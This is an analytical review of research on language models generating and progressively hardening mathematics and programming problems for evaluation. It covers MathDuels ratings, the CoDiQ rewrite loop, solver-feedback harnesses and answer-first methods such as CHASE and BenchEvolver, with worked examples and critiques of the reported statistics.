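MathDuels had 19 entrants, drawn from 15 models by ten companies. Four models entered twice, at high and low reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Each entrant wrote 30 problems, five in each of six fields: analysis, algebra, geometry and topology, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, and applied and computational mathematics. The verifier, GPT-5.4, excluded 11 of the 570 problems as invalid. The 18 entrants that had not written a given problem each attempted it once, which gave 559 × 18 = 10,062 results.

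Xu and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to these results, fixing Grok 4.1 Fast's solver rating at 1500 Elo points. An entrant's author rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its solver and author ratings.

An author could try to raise its rating by writing problems that it can't solve and attaching any answer. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the credit for a problem when the author's own answer is wrong. The problem stays in the duel if the verifier can establish the right answer, but it counts as no harder than the average problem that the author answered correctly. If that average is 1400, a problem of difficulty 1900 with a wrong answer counts as 1400, while one of difficulty 1200 still counts as 1200. This cap removes the reward for hard problems with careless answers, but it also gives an author little credit for a sound problem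 that it can't solve, although such problems would be the most interesting kind for other purposes.

### What each stage contributes

Xu and colleagues measured what each stage contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method and compares the results. They used the four strongest author models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all at high effort. In direct generation, the author model received a field and wrote a problem in one step. A second version added meta-prompting, and the full version also added amplification. Solvers made 432 attempts at the problems from each version. The researchers also measured errors when solvers could write and run programs.

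| Version | Errors without code | Errors with code | Net errors removed by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 22 (5.1%) | 13 (3.0%) | 9 (41% of errors) |
| With meta-prompting | 41 (9.5%) | 30 (6.9%) | 11 (27%) |
| With meta-prompting and amplification | 108 (25.0%) | 91 (21.1%) | 17 (16%) |

Amplification adds more difficulty than meta-prompting by three measures. Without code, meta-prompting multiplied the error rate by 1.9 and amplification multiplied it by 2.6. Meta-prompting added 19 errors and amplification added 67, or 78% of the total increase. On the Rasch scale, the shifts are about 0.7 logits for meta-prompting and 1.2 for amplification. Xu and colleagues say that each stage roughly doubles the error rate, which understates the difference between the stages.

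The effect of meta-prompting is also less certain. The 432 attempts aren't independent, because several solvers attempted the same problem. The total would fit four authors writing 36 problems each, with the other three attempting every problem, which would make 144 problems per version. If a problem tends to defeat either all three solvers or none, the experiment gives little more information than 144 independent attempts. In that case the rise from 5.1% to 9.5% could well be chance, but the rise from 9.5% to 25.0% almost certainly isn't.

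The ablation doesn't test amplification on directly generated problems, so we can't tell how much amplification depends on the meta-prompting before it. Amplification may work just as well on a problem written in one step, in which case meta-prompting would hardly be worth doing. Or the self-written prompt may produce a better starting point, with more room for improvement, so that its main benefit appears only after the rewrite.

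Nor does the ablation separate the instructions from the extra thinking. Each stage gives the author another chance to work on the problem, and this alone may help. All four models that entered the duel twice wrote harder problems at the higher effort, with the same prompts:

| Model | Solver rating, low to high effort | Author rating, low to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1797 to 2214 (+417) | 1208 to 1624 (+416) |
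| GPT-5.4 | 1958 to 2268 (+310) | 1315 to 1473 (+158) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1568 to 1922 (+354) | 1091 to 1218 (+127) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1264 to 1944 (+680) | 1226 to 1401 (+175) |

Amplification's shift of 1.2 logits is about 200 Elo points, which is similar to the change in author ratings from more effort. The comparison is rough because the ablation used different problems and probably fewer solvers, but it makes extra thinking a serious alternative explanation for the shift. A direct test would let an author spend as much thought on a single step as it now spends on all three.

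### What the code results rule out

Running code removed few of the errors on amplified problems. Amplification added 67 errors without code and 61 with it, so calculation slips explain little of the increase. Code removed a larger share of the errors on directly generated problems (9 of 22). These counts are small, but they suggest that a strong solver's failures on directly generated problems are often due to slips that a program would have prevented, and that such slips account for a much smaller share of failures after amplification.

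The results support the conclusion that most failures don't come from work the solver could hand to a program. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that the problems mainly test mathematical reasoning, but the failures could have other causes. Some labour is awkward to program, such as a long argument by cases or the classification of abstract structures. A solver that misreads an obscure condition will write a program for the wrong problem, and code doesn't help when the gold answer is wrong.

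Running code can also make depth unnecessary. A program that tries all 1,024 subsets of the numbers from 1 to 10 finds the answer 169 without separating odd from even. A standard matching algorithm finds that 30 dominoes fit on the chessboard with two missing corners, without any colouring. Some of the 17 errors that code removed from the amplified problems may therefore have been failures of insight that a search made up for. The result with code doesn't set an upper limit on depth or prove that depth caused the remaining errors.

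Defects need particular attention because amplification pushes the author toward the limit of what it can write correctly. In the main duel, the verifier excluded only about 2% of the problems. In the ablation, all three versions have exactly 432 attempts, so either the verifier found nothing to exclude, or Xu and colleagues replaced the invalid problems or left them in. If they left them in, even a few could account for many of the errors. For example, if there were 144 amplified problems and seven had wrong gold answers, three solvers failing on each would account for 21 of the 108 errors.

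Faults also become more common when people select problems for being unsolved. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built Apex, a set of competition problems that leading models of 2025 had failed. Late in the process, more thorough checks of the questions and the human solutions removed half of the problems, reducing the set from 24 to 12. That rate isn't an estimate for MathDuels, which keeps both easy and hard problems. People also wrote the Apex problems, and some faults may have arisen when the researchers converted proof questions into questions with a single answer. But if someone picks out only the amplified problems that every solver fails, many of those may be faulty too.

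Xu and colleagues also let both the authors and the solvers run code. Their table reports 84 errors in 432 attempts and a rate of 21.8%, but 84 out of 432 is 19.4%. Since 94 errors would give 21.8%, one digit is probably wrong. Either rate is close to the 21.1% for authors without code. Xu and colleagues take this to confirm that the difficulty is intrinsic to the mathematics and that tools can't inflate it. A more modest explanation is that calculation didn't limit these authors, or that they made little use of the tool. Telling them to search by computer for problems with surprising answers might have had a different effect.

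### Good solvers are not always good authors

Although all the problems had gone through the three stages, 39% of the valid ones were solved by every solver that attempted them, so they don't help to distinguish one solver from another. Even in discrete mathematics, the hardest field, average accuracy was 82.5%. The duel included many weaker authors, whereas the ablation used only the four best, so the jump to a 25% error rate shows what amplification does for strong authors. It might do much less for weaker ones.

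GPT-5.4 had the highest solver rating, 2268, against 2214 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini had the highest author rating, 1624, against 1473 for GPT-5.4, and its problems had the lowest average solve rate, 62.9%. This put Gemini first overall, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' overall ratings, 1856–2000 and 1798–1975, overlap considerably.

The differences are larger further down the rankings. Grok 4.20 was seventh of the 19 as a solver, with a rating of 1950, and last as an author, with a rating of 1020. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was last as a solver but eighth as an author. Across all 19 entrants, the published solver and author ratings have a rank correlation of 0.59. Better solvers tend to write harder problems, but solving ability alone doesn't reliably predict which models will be good authors. Xu and colleagues found that weak authors tended to write textbook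 exercises, which suggests that Grok 4.20 failed to look for unusual problems more than it lacked the mathematics to write them.

Small differences in author rating are less reliable than the order of the highest- and lowest-rated authors. The estimated difficulty of a problem that every solver gets right depends on the penalty in the Rasch fit, so the average for an author with many such problems partly reflects the size of that penalty. The average also doesn't show how much difficulty varies among an author's problems. A solver with GPT-5.4's rating should solve a problem of difficulty 1624, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 98% of the time. Gemini's value as an author therefore comes from its hardest problems, and two authors with equal averages could differ greatly in how many hard problems they write.

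In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) argue against rewarding difficulty alone, because it takes no skill to defeat a solver with an impossible question, such as asking it to guess a number between one and a million. In their test, an author must write a question that exactly one of two given solvers answers correctly. The author first tries four rounds of questions on both solvers and sees a summary of their solutions, then writes the final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that question three times to establish the gold answer, and if the three answers disagree, the session doesn't count as a success. Each author had ten sessions with each of the 190 possible pairs of twenty solvers.

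The best of the five author models succeeded in 44.9% of sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded most often with one small and one large solver, and least often with two large ones, where the question has to be very hard and also fall into a narrow gap. Strong models therefore often misjudge how hard their questions are, even after testing the solvers. In MathDuels the author doesn't test the solvers first and, unsurprisingly, many of its amplified problems are easy for every solver.

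Pratt and colleagues found that success followed general ability, which seems to conflict with the results for Grok 4.20. But a correlation of 0.59 also means that ability matters, and a test with only five authors can easily miss exceptions. The tasks also differ. An author in MathDuels only has to make a valid problem as hard as possible, and is not penalized for making it too hard. The verifier removes questions like the guessing game, which partly answers the objection. But a valid problem that every solver fails still receives the highest credit, even though it separates the solvers no better than one they all solve.

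### Problems from newer models

Xu and colleagues expect the duel to stay difficult as models improve, because stronger models will also write harder problems. To test this, they treated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as newcomers and looked at how the three best earlier solvers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, did on their problems. Of the newcomers' problems, 27.6% went unsolved by at least one of the three, compared with 8.0% of problems by the other 17 entrants.

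The paper reports 275 problems from the newcomers, which can't be right for this run, because the two authors wrote only 30 each, 60 in total. The percentage may still be correct, since 16 of 58 problems would give 27.6% if the verifier excluded two of the 60. The 275 could come from a larger run that Xu and colleagues didn't describe alongside it. Even with 58 problems, the gap between 27.6% and 8.0% is too large to be chance, though the 27.6% would be uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way.

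A problem counts here if any one of three strong solvers fails, so the figure makes the problems sound harder than they are. The solvers' average failure rate could be as low as 9.2%, if no two solvers failed the same problem. Each solver also had only one attempt, so "defeated" often means only that a solver failed once. If three solvers each get a problem right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will fail it 14% of the time. Such chance mistakes affect the other authors' problems too, so they don't explain the whole gap.

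*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) shows how much a single attempt can exaggerate a question's difficulty. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers. After five leading models had made one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. Three of the models then made 20 attempts each, which reduced the number to 16. Two models that think for much longer then made three attempts each, which left 2. These questions were much harder than most in MathDuels, and the last step used stronger solvers as well as more attempts. Still, models of the same generation could solve most of the questions that all five had failed on the first attempt. One attempt per problem is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of problems, as in the ablation, but not to decide that a particular problem is too hard for a solver.

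The newcomer result also comes from comparing only one pair of newcomers with one set of earlier leaders. Both newcomers were exceptionally good solvers and authors, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being better. Grok 4.20 was released in the same month as Gemini 3.1 Pro but wrote the easiest problems of all, so a new model doesn't automatically make the duel harder.

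Xu and colleagues update MathDuels' public leaderboard as models appear, but the ratings above are for models from early 2026 or before, and models' mathematical ability has risen quickly. On MathArena, an evaluation platform that Dekoninck and colleagues maintain, the best score rose from just under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year. Dekoninck and colleagues also compared newer models as question writers. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each wrote 65 questions from recent research papers, and four solvers attempted every question twice without tools.

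| Solver | Questions by GPT-6.1 Sol | Questions by Opus 5.5 | Questions by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 83.9% | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.5% | 60.8% | 47.7% |

As in MathDuels, a GPT model was the best solver and a Gemini model wrote the hardest questions. These were the hardest for all four solvers, including Gemini itself, although Gemini ran at medium effort as a solver because of repeated failures at high effort.

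Nobody reviewed the questions, so some may be defective, but defects can explain only a small part of Gemini's failures. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the recorded answer in 116 of 130 attempts on Gemini's questions, two per question, so it found that answer at least once on at least 58 of the 65. Even if the other seven were all faulty, they would account for at most 14 of Gemini's 63 failures. The remaining failures were on questions whose recorded answer GPT-6.1 Sol found at least once.

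The experiment used neither meta-prompting nor amplification. The authoring model took each question and its answer from a paper, so Gemini could ask about results that it couldn't derive itself, and it may have chosen harder results than the other models did. The similarity to MathDuels is therefore stronger evidence that solving and authoring are different skills than it is for any particular prompt. The experiment also counts against the expectation that authoring models will keep pace with solvers, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered around nine in ten questions correctly whichever model wrote them, including questions based on new research. A model that writes its own problems would probably need more than one round of amplification against a solver this strong.

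## What happens when a model is asked again and again to make a problem harder?

In MathDuels, one round of amplification raised the solvers' error rate from 9.5% to 25.0%, so an obvious next step is to repeat it. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDiQ*, had a model rewrite the same problem up to eight times. Each round has four steps:

1. The author receives the latest version with the question "Can you make it more difficult?" and writes a new one.
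2. A scorer compares the difficulty of the two versions.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the new version is solvable, which here means that it is a valid problem.
4. If the new version is unsolvable or scores lower than the previous one, the loop discards it and stops. Otherwise, the new version becomes the start of the next round. A tie doesn't stop the loop.

The result is a sequence of problems from the seed to the last accepted version. No step requires a gold answer.

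Peng and colleagues tested two prompts. The direct prompt asks only for a "significantly more challenging, competition-level version", a much larger increase than Evol-Instruct's "bit harder". The longer prompt adds six strategies, from which the author picks one or two.

| Strategy | What the author changes | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality and constraints | Makes the input too large for the simple method | Summing part of a list becomes summing parts of a long list that keeps changing |
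| Mathematical abstraction | Rules out simulation, so that the solver needs a formula or structure | The greatest common divisor of two numbers becomes the sum of the divisors for all pairs up to 10 million |
| Inverse and constructive | Asks for an input that gives a stated result | Sorting a list becomes constructing a list that a standard method sorts as slowly as possible |
| State explosion | Adds conditions that the solver must track together | Climbing stairs in steps of 1 or 2 becomes covering a 3-by-N grid with dominoes |
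| Theorem disguise | Hides a known algorithm behind an unrelated story | Choosing compatible intervals becomes choosing chords of a circle that don't cross |
| Edge cases and rigour | Adds degenerate inputs, precision requirements or proofs | Dividing two numbers becomes dividing numbers of about 1,000 digits, including by zero |

The second and third strategies are the most direct attempts to add depth, while the last seems more likely to add labour or hidden requirements. Under the longer prompt, the author must also avoid simply enlarging the input and write a problem whose solution needs two or three non-obvious intermediate steps.

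### One problem through three rounds

Peng and colleagues illustrate the loop with a programming problem. Given a list of numbers, the solver must count the subsequences (selections that keep the original order) with an odd sum. For the list 1, 1, 1 the answer is 4, because each of the three single numbers is odd and so is the sum of all three.

A program can solve this with a table of two counts, one for selections with an even sum and one for those with an odd sum. It goes through the list once and updates both counts at each number, since the number can be included or left out. The rewrites add conditions on the remainders of the sum and the length. The table below combines the conditions on the sum into one.

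| Version | Remainder of the sum | Remainder of the length | Counts in the table | Difficulty | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 when divided by 2 | Any | 2 | | |
| Round 1 | 1 when divided by 6 | 0 when divided by 2 | 12 | Increased | Yes |
| Round 2 | 7 when divided by 30 | 2 when divided by 4 | 120 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Round 3 | 1,117 when divided by 2,310 | 2 when divided by 8 | 18,480 | Increased | No |

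The rounds add work, mostly for the computer, but they don't make the problem deeper, because the method stays the same. The program still goes through the list once and updates every count, and only the table grows. The solver doesn't need to merge the conditions, since tracking each remainder separately gives the same number of counts.

The first rewrite may even remove an idea. If the list contains an odd number, we can pair each selection that includes this number with the same selection without it. One selection in each pair has an odd sum, so the answer for a list of n numbers is 2ⁿ⁻¹. This shortcut fails once the length and the remainder on division by 3 also matter, so the solver has to use the routine table.

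This sort of rewrite goes against the prompt's instruction, under "state explosion", not to add variables that don't interact. The pipeline still scored rounds 1 and 3 as harder than the versions before them, so its difficulty score can rise when a rewrite only makes the problem more laborious.

It rejected round 3, which is a dull but valid problem, for two reasons. First, solving it for a list of 100,000 numbers would take about 1.8 billion operations, while programming contests typically allow 100 million to 1 billion. Halving the maximum length of the list would fix this. Second, Peng and colleagues object that the answer would almost always be zero, because only about one selection in 18,480 meets all the conditions. This is true only of short lists. A list of 14 numbers has 16,384 selections, so on average fewer than one qualifies. But a list of 30 has over a billion, of which about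 58,000 should qualify, and the problem allows lists thousands of times longer.

Remainder conditions can also make a deep problem. A well-known olympiad problem asks how many sets of p numbers from 1 to 2p have a sum divisible by p, where p is an odd prime. The solution takes the members of a set that are at most p and raises each by one, with p going back to 1. If there are k such members, and k is neither 0 nor p, each move changes the sum's remainder by k. Repeating the move therefore sorts these sets into groups of p, with each remainder appearing once per group, so exactly one set in each group qualifies. The two remaining sets, 1 to p and p + 1 to 2p, both qualify. For p = 3, this gives 18/3 + 2 = 8 sets. The problem has only one condition on the sum and one on the size of the set, but the solver has to find the grouping.

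### More reasoning, higher scores and fewer solvable problems

Peng and colleagues ran the loop on 200 fairly easy seeds, half from mathematics and half from programming, and measured difficulty in two ways. In the first, a language model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, sorts a batch of problems into G groups from easiest to hardest, and a problem in group j scores (j − 1)/(G − 1). In the second, a small network predicts whether Qwen3-8B will succeed, based on the model's internal activations as it begins to answer. Peng and colleagues convert these predictions to the same scale.

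The table gives each author's results with the direct prompt, then with the six strategies. The scores, in percent, are for the hardest solvable problem the author reached.

| Author | Reasoning tokens | Ranking score | Network score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3,386 → 7,144 | 71.2 → 73.2 | 65.8 → 83.3 | 68.5 → 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5,528 → 8,057 | 68.5 → 63.8 | 74.4 → 61.5 | 71.5 → 62.7 |
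| Qwen3-32B | 1,239 → 4,894 | 50.6 → 63.0 | 54.8 → 46.5 | 52.7 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,076 → 5,282 | 45.9 → 53.9 | 44.4 → 44.2 | 45.2 → 49.1 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 1,230 → 3,638 | 48.8 → 54.7 | 43.7 → 30.0 | 46.3 → 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,131 → 4,156 | 39.2 → 49.8 | 59.6 → 41.9 | 49.4 → 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,420 → 4,422 | 36.8 → 49.1 | 40.4 → 42.7 | 38.6 → 45.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 845 → 2,976 | 25.6 → 32.3 | 37.1 → 37.3 | 31.4 → 34.8 |
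| Qwen3-0.6B | 314 → 2,053 | 17.2 → 22.4 | 35.0 → 29.2 | 26.1 → 25.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that as models use more reasoning tokens to write problems, the problems get harder but fewer are solvable. Smaller models soon start to write invalid problems when they use the strategies, whereas most problems from GLM-4.6, the strongest problem writer, remain solvable. The difficulty of the larger models' problems levels off in later rounds, either because the models have reached their limit or because the scorers can't tell very hard problems apart.

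The lengths of the runs show the trade-off between difficulty and solvability. All nine models completed fewer rounds with the strategies than with the direct prompt. With the strategies, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 1.0 round, Qwen3-1.7B 1.4 and GLM-4.6 2.7. When Peng and colleagues removed the solvability check for three Qwen models, the models' averages rose from 2.2–3.4 rounds to about 5.6–6, so unsolvable problems had been ending most of the runs.

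The strategies raised the average scores of these three models by 10 to 17 points without the check, but lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.6 points with it. They seem to produce larger increases in scored difficulty but also more broken problems. A weak model may therefore do better with the direct prompt if the problems have to be solvable.

The link with reasoning tokens is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between tokens and the two scores. Correlating the averages of ten models gives the same values. These are the nine models above, using the strategies, and a generator that Peng and colleagues trained. Each correlation therefore has only ten points, one per model. More capable models may both reason longer and write harder problems, without the longer reasoning making the problems harder.

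Comparing each author with itself gives a less favourable result. The strategies increased every author's reasoning by a factor of 1.5 to 6.5, but lowered the average score of four of the nine. Difficulty rose over successive rounds for most authors. But the number of rewrites rises along with the tokens, and the loop discards any version that scores lower than the one before, so the scores of the versions it keeps can't fall.

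### What the scores measure

A more basic weakness is that the two scoring methods often give conflicting results on whether the strategies helped. The ranking score rose for eight of the nine author models, but the network score rose for only three. For Qwen3-8B, one score rose by 10.6 points and the other fell by 17.7, so averaging them hides the conflict.

The ranking model's prompt lists the number of steps and calculations and the presence of hidden pitfalls among its criteria, so it should give high scores to laborious or obscure problems even if they contain no new idea. The network's score is closer to a solve rate, since Peng and colleagues trained it on whether Qwen3-8B answered correctly. However, it predicts the failures of one small model working without extended reasoning, and it was right on only 72.5% of the test problems. It also depends on the kind of signal that Lugoloobi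 and Russell found hard to recover from a model's activations. This signal weakened as reinforcement learning made a model more capable, while the signal for human difficulty ratings grew stronger.

Both scores are relative, so experiments are hard to compare. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.4 when the solvability check was used and 36.3 when it wasn't. On a fixed scale, removing a restriction couldn't lower the difficulty of the hardest problem found, so the scores must depend on which other problems are in the comparison.

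Peng and colleagues also suggest that the token count can measure difficulty. Palod and colleagues' maze experiment is one reason to doubt this, and defective problems are another. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when a question lacked a necessary premise, often because they kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. A model that starts from its own defective problem might do the same, and its long reasoning would then be mistaken for a sign of difficulty.

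None of these measurements shows how often a solver fails on the rewritten problems. *BenchEvolver* (2026), by contrast, accepts a rewritten programming problem only after target models have attempted it and their pass rate has dropped.

### Fourteen rounds against an actual solver

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis*, used solve rates to measure the effect of repeated hardening. They began with 50 problems that DeepSeek-V4-Pro always solved, had the same model rewrite them for 14 rounds, and gave it four attempts at each version. They compared a procedure with fixed instructions to one that revised its instructions as it went. When the model failed a valid problem, a second model turned the weakness this exposed into a reusable technique for writing problems. After each round, the second model could also change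 the prompts and workflow if a trial showed that the change lowered the solve rate without lowering the share of valid problems or raising the cost too much.

| Round | Solve rate, fixed instructions | Solve rate, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| 10 | 72.5% | 57.0% |
| 12 | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| 14 | 73.5% | 50.0% |

With fixed instructions, the model made progress for about eight rounds and then stopped. The later changes of two or three points are small enough to be chance. With revised instructions, it continued to 50%, which suggests that the fixed instructions had limited its progress, rather than its ability to write harder problems.

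This conclusion depends on the problems being valid. Three models checked each version, but Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the problems were valid or how often a rewrite failed. A failed rewrite leaves the previous version in place, so difficulty could have plateaued either because the new versions were no harder or because few of them passed the checks.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues applied the original and the final instructions to 50 new mathematics problems. After ten rounds, the solve rate was 70.0% with the original instructions and 52.0% with the final ones. But the published solve rates for the original instructions at rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 are identical to those in the first experiment. Different problems are very unlikely to produce the same four figures, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The second test therefore only weakly confirms the plateau.

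Feedback from solvers also mattered in *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote problems from the AIME 2024 competition without seeing any solver's results, the problems became easier. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%, and four other solvers also improved. The scores on these rewritten problems are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight problems. With feedback and five rounds of revised procedures, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 32.2%.

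The added difficulty was often extra work. Chen and colleagues found that the new mathematics problems required more precise calculation, more tracking of cases and stricter answer formats. In one seed problem, the solver counts the ways to place black and white chips on a 5-by-5 board so that each row and column has chips of only one colour and no further chip fits. The colours of the rows and columns determine the placement, so the answer is (2⁵ − 2)² + 2 = 902. By round 5, the board was 3 by 5 and the solver also had to exclude every placement that used any of four marked squares. The same method gives (2³ − 2)(2⁵ − 2) + 2 = 182 placements, and the solver then only has to check cases to find the 14 that avoid the marked squares.

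Solve rates can also fall over many rounds when the underlying task stays the same. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite standard algorithmic problems up to ten times, with programs checking that each answer stayed the same. On problems with a known fast algorithm, the average accuracy of twelve solvers fell from 86.0% to 56.4%. Most of the rewriting disguised the task, although the procedure could also search for more awkward test inputs. About half of the drop came in the first three steps. The last three had almost no effect, partly because the loop stopped once its own panel of solvers failed, and half of the problem families had stopped by the seventh step.

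### How the rewrites fail

Peng and colleagues collected 39,038 failed rewrites from CoDiQ. In 26,122 of them, the problem was unsolvable according to the check. Of these unsolvable problems, 8,630 lacked definitions or information and 8,142 had conflicting conditions, together 64%. Only 7% would take too long to compute, like the third version of the subsequence problem.

These counts come from the reasons models gave for rejecting problems, which Peng and colleagues grouped by automatic clustering and then by hand. About 3,100 rejected problems fell under headings such as "no suitable algorithm", "overly complex" or "requires specific capability", and some of these may be valid problems that were too hard for the checking model. The check also accepts some invalid problems, since human experts found only 82% of a sample of accepted problems to be valid.

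The other 12,916 rewrites, about a third of the failures, were solvable but scored as easier than the versions they replaced. The most common reasons were simpler constraints (3,245), smaller numerical ranges (2,890) and the removal of a key condition (2,654). Some of these rewrites may have been misjudged, because a smaller range reduces the work but doesn't necessarily make the idea behind the solution easier to find.

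*RePro* (2026) provides independent evidence that harder problems are more difficult to rewrite correctly. With two existing rewriting methods, about 90% of the gold answers were correct when the seeds came from the two easiest levels of MATH, but only 75% to 80% were correct when the seeds came from the two hardest. The problem statements didn't get noticeably worse, and at least 89% were well defined at every level. This matters in a loop because each round starts from a harder seed than the last. CoDiQ can't reveal this kind of error because it doesn't produce gold answers.

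Faults can also accumulate. If each accepted rewrite had a 10% chance of introducing a fault that the check missed, and later rewrites never repaired it, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the problems would be sound after eight rounds. CoDiQ's prompt requests only the new statement, so the model can add a condition without working out a full solution, the step most likely to reveal a missing definition or two conflicting conditions.

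## Why do some methods write the solution before the question?

Most of the prompts described so far have the model change the statement first and find the answer later, if at all. This order doesn't guarantee that the new problem has an answer or needs new reasoning. Many of CoDiQ's rewrites were unsolvable, and its subsequence problem grew without needing a new method.

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, raise a further objection to writing the question first. If a model writes a problem and then solves it to get the gold answer, it has to be able to solve the problem, or the gold answer will probably be wrong. The argument is slightly too strong, since a model that solves a problem once may fail the next time, but it explains why they start from the answer instead. Building a problem can be much easier than solving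 it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is quick, but finding the two prime factors of 8,051 requires a search.

The simplest way to start from an answer is to reverse an existing problem. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hide one number in a solved problem, give the original answer as a fact, and ask for the hidden number. For example, a reversed problem might say that four pens and two 5-dollar notebooks cost 22 dollars, and ask for the price of a pen. The answer, 3, is known in advance. But a reversed problem can have more than one answer. There are 210 ways to choose 4 people from 10, and also 210 ways to choose 6, so a problem that hides the 4 has two answers. A verifier therefore solves each new problem and rejects it if the answer isn't unique.

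Reversing problems doesn't reliably make them harder. When the problems were reversed, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024, while Gemma3-27B's rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on AIME 2025. Part of that rise may come from guessing, because the answer to a reversed problem is a number from the original statement, and these tend to be smaller than AIME answers, which go up to 999. To control the difficulty, an author has to change what the solution requires.

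### Changing an algorithm until the old one fails

A small version of an example from *BenchEvolver* shows how this works in programming. In the seed problem, the solver counts the copies of a list that keep the differences between neighbouring numbers and stay within given bounds. Suppose the list is 1, 3. The copy's first number must be between 1 and 6, and its second between 1 and 4. The second number is always 2 more than the first, so the first can be at most 2. The two possible copies are therefore 1, 3 and 2, 4. For longer lists, a program finds the range of first numbers that each position's bounds allow and takes the overlap.

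The author can turn this into a harder problem in four steps:

1. It replaces the difference with XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers and writes 1 wherever they differ. In binary, 1 is 01 and 3 is 11, so their XOR is 10, or 2. Neighbours in the copy must now have the same XOR as in the original.
2. It confirms that the old method fails. If the second number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, the first must be 3, 0, 1 or 6. These values don't form a range. A program that converts only the ends, 1 and 4, into 3 and 6 and accepts everything between them would count four copies, which is wrong.
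3. It writes a program that works. One method splits each range into blocks of numbers that share all but their last few binary digits. The range from 1 to 4 splits into 1, 2–3 and 4, and XOR turns these into 3, 0–1 and 6, which are again complete blocks. The program then counts the first numbers that every bound allows, here 1, 3 and 6.
4. It runs the program on test inputs to get the gold answers, in this case 3, and writes a statement that describes what the program computes.

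The statement doesn't mention blocks, so the solver has to find that idea or recognise a standard technique. The *BenchEvolver* project page reports that the solvers' success fell from 8 out of 8 attempts on the seed to 4 out of 8 on the full-size version, which has up to 100,000 numbers as large as a billion.

Writing the solution first guarantees that the tests match the program, but the problem statement can still be wrong even when the program is correct. For example, the paper's summary of the XOR problem allows an empty list, which has no first number to count, though that may only be a slip in the summary.

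### Building a problem from parts that can be checked

CHASE, which Patel and colleagues introduced, builds a large problem from small pieces rather than by changing an algorithm, and a verifier checks each piece separately. In the mathematics version, the author model starts from a school word problem with a known answer, for example that Jack has 4 pens. It adds that Jill has three times as many and asks how many she has. If two other models confirm the answer, 12, the pipeline joins the texts, drops the first question and continues from Jill's pens. The finished problem has between two and eight linked parts, and the solver has to work through all of them, while the author model only has to solve one new part at a time.

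In the programming version, the author first writes short helper functions, which the pipeline runs to check that they work. The author then receives ten of them, writes a larger function that uses at least four, and describes in words what this function does. The solver gets the description and has to find the right helpers in a collection that also contains 100 irrelevant ones. In the third version, the author writes a question and the points that make up its answer, then spreads these points over several long documents. Other documents contain answers to similar questions, and the verifier checks that they contain no part of the real answer.

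Patel and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best in every domain. The table also includes GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the programming and mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote the document questions and answered 55.3% of them correctly.

| Domain | Problems | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini before filtering (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 671 | 63.2% | 50.2% | At least 66% |
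| Programming | 500 | 38.2% | 18.8% | 31% |
| School mathematics | 500 | 65.4% | 48.4% | 79–89% |

The last column is needed because Patel and colleagues also filtered the finished problems. They had GPT-4o-mini attempt them, then discarded about three quarters of the mathematics problems it solved, about half of the programming problems it solved, and half of the document questions it answered correctly twice. The number of problems before and after filtering gives a rough estimate of the original solve rates. For mathematics, this estimate is 89%, while working back from the final score gives 79%.

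In mathematics, the filter added more difficulty than linking the parts did. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.2% on GSM8K, one of the two sources of the seeds, so linking the parts lowered its score by perhaps 5 to 15 points and the filter by another 30 to 40. The final problems had 3.5 parts on average. A model that solved each part as reliably as a GSM8K problem would solve 3.5 of them correctly 81% of the time, so the labour of solving several parts is enough to explain the drop from linking them. The programming problems, by contrast, were hard for GPT-4o-mini even before filtering.

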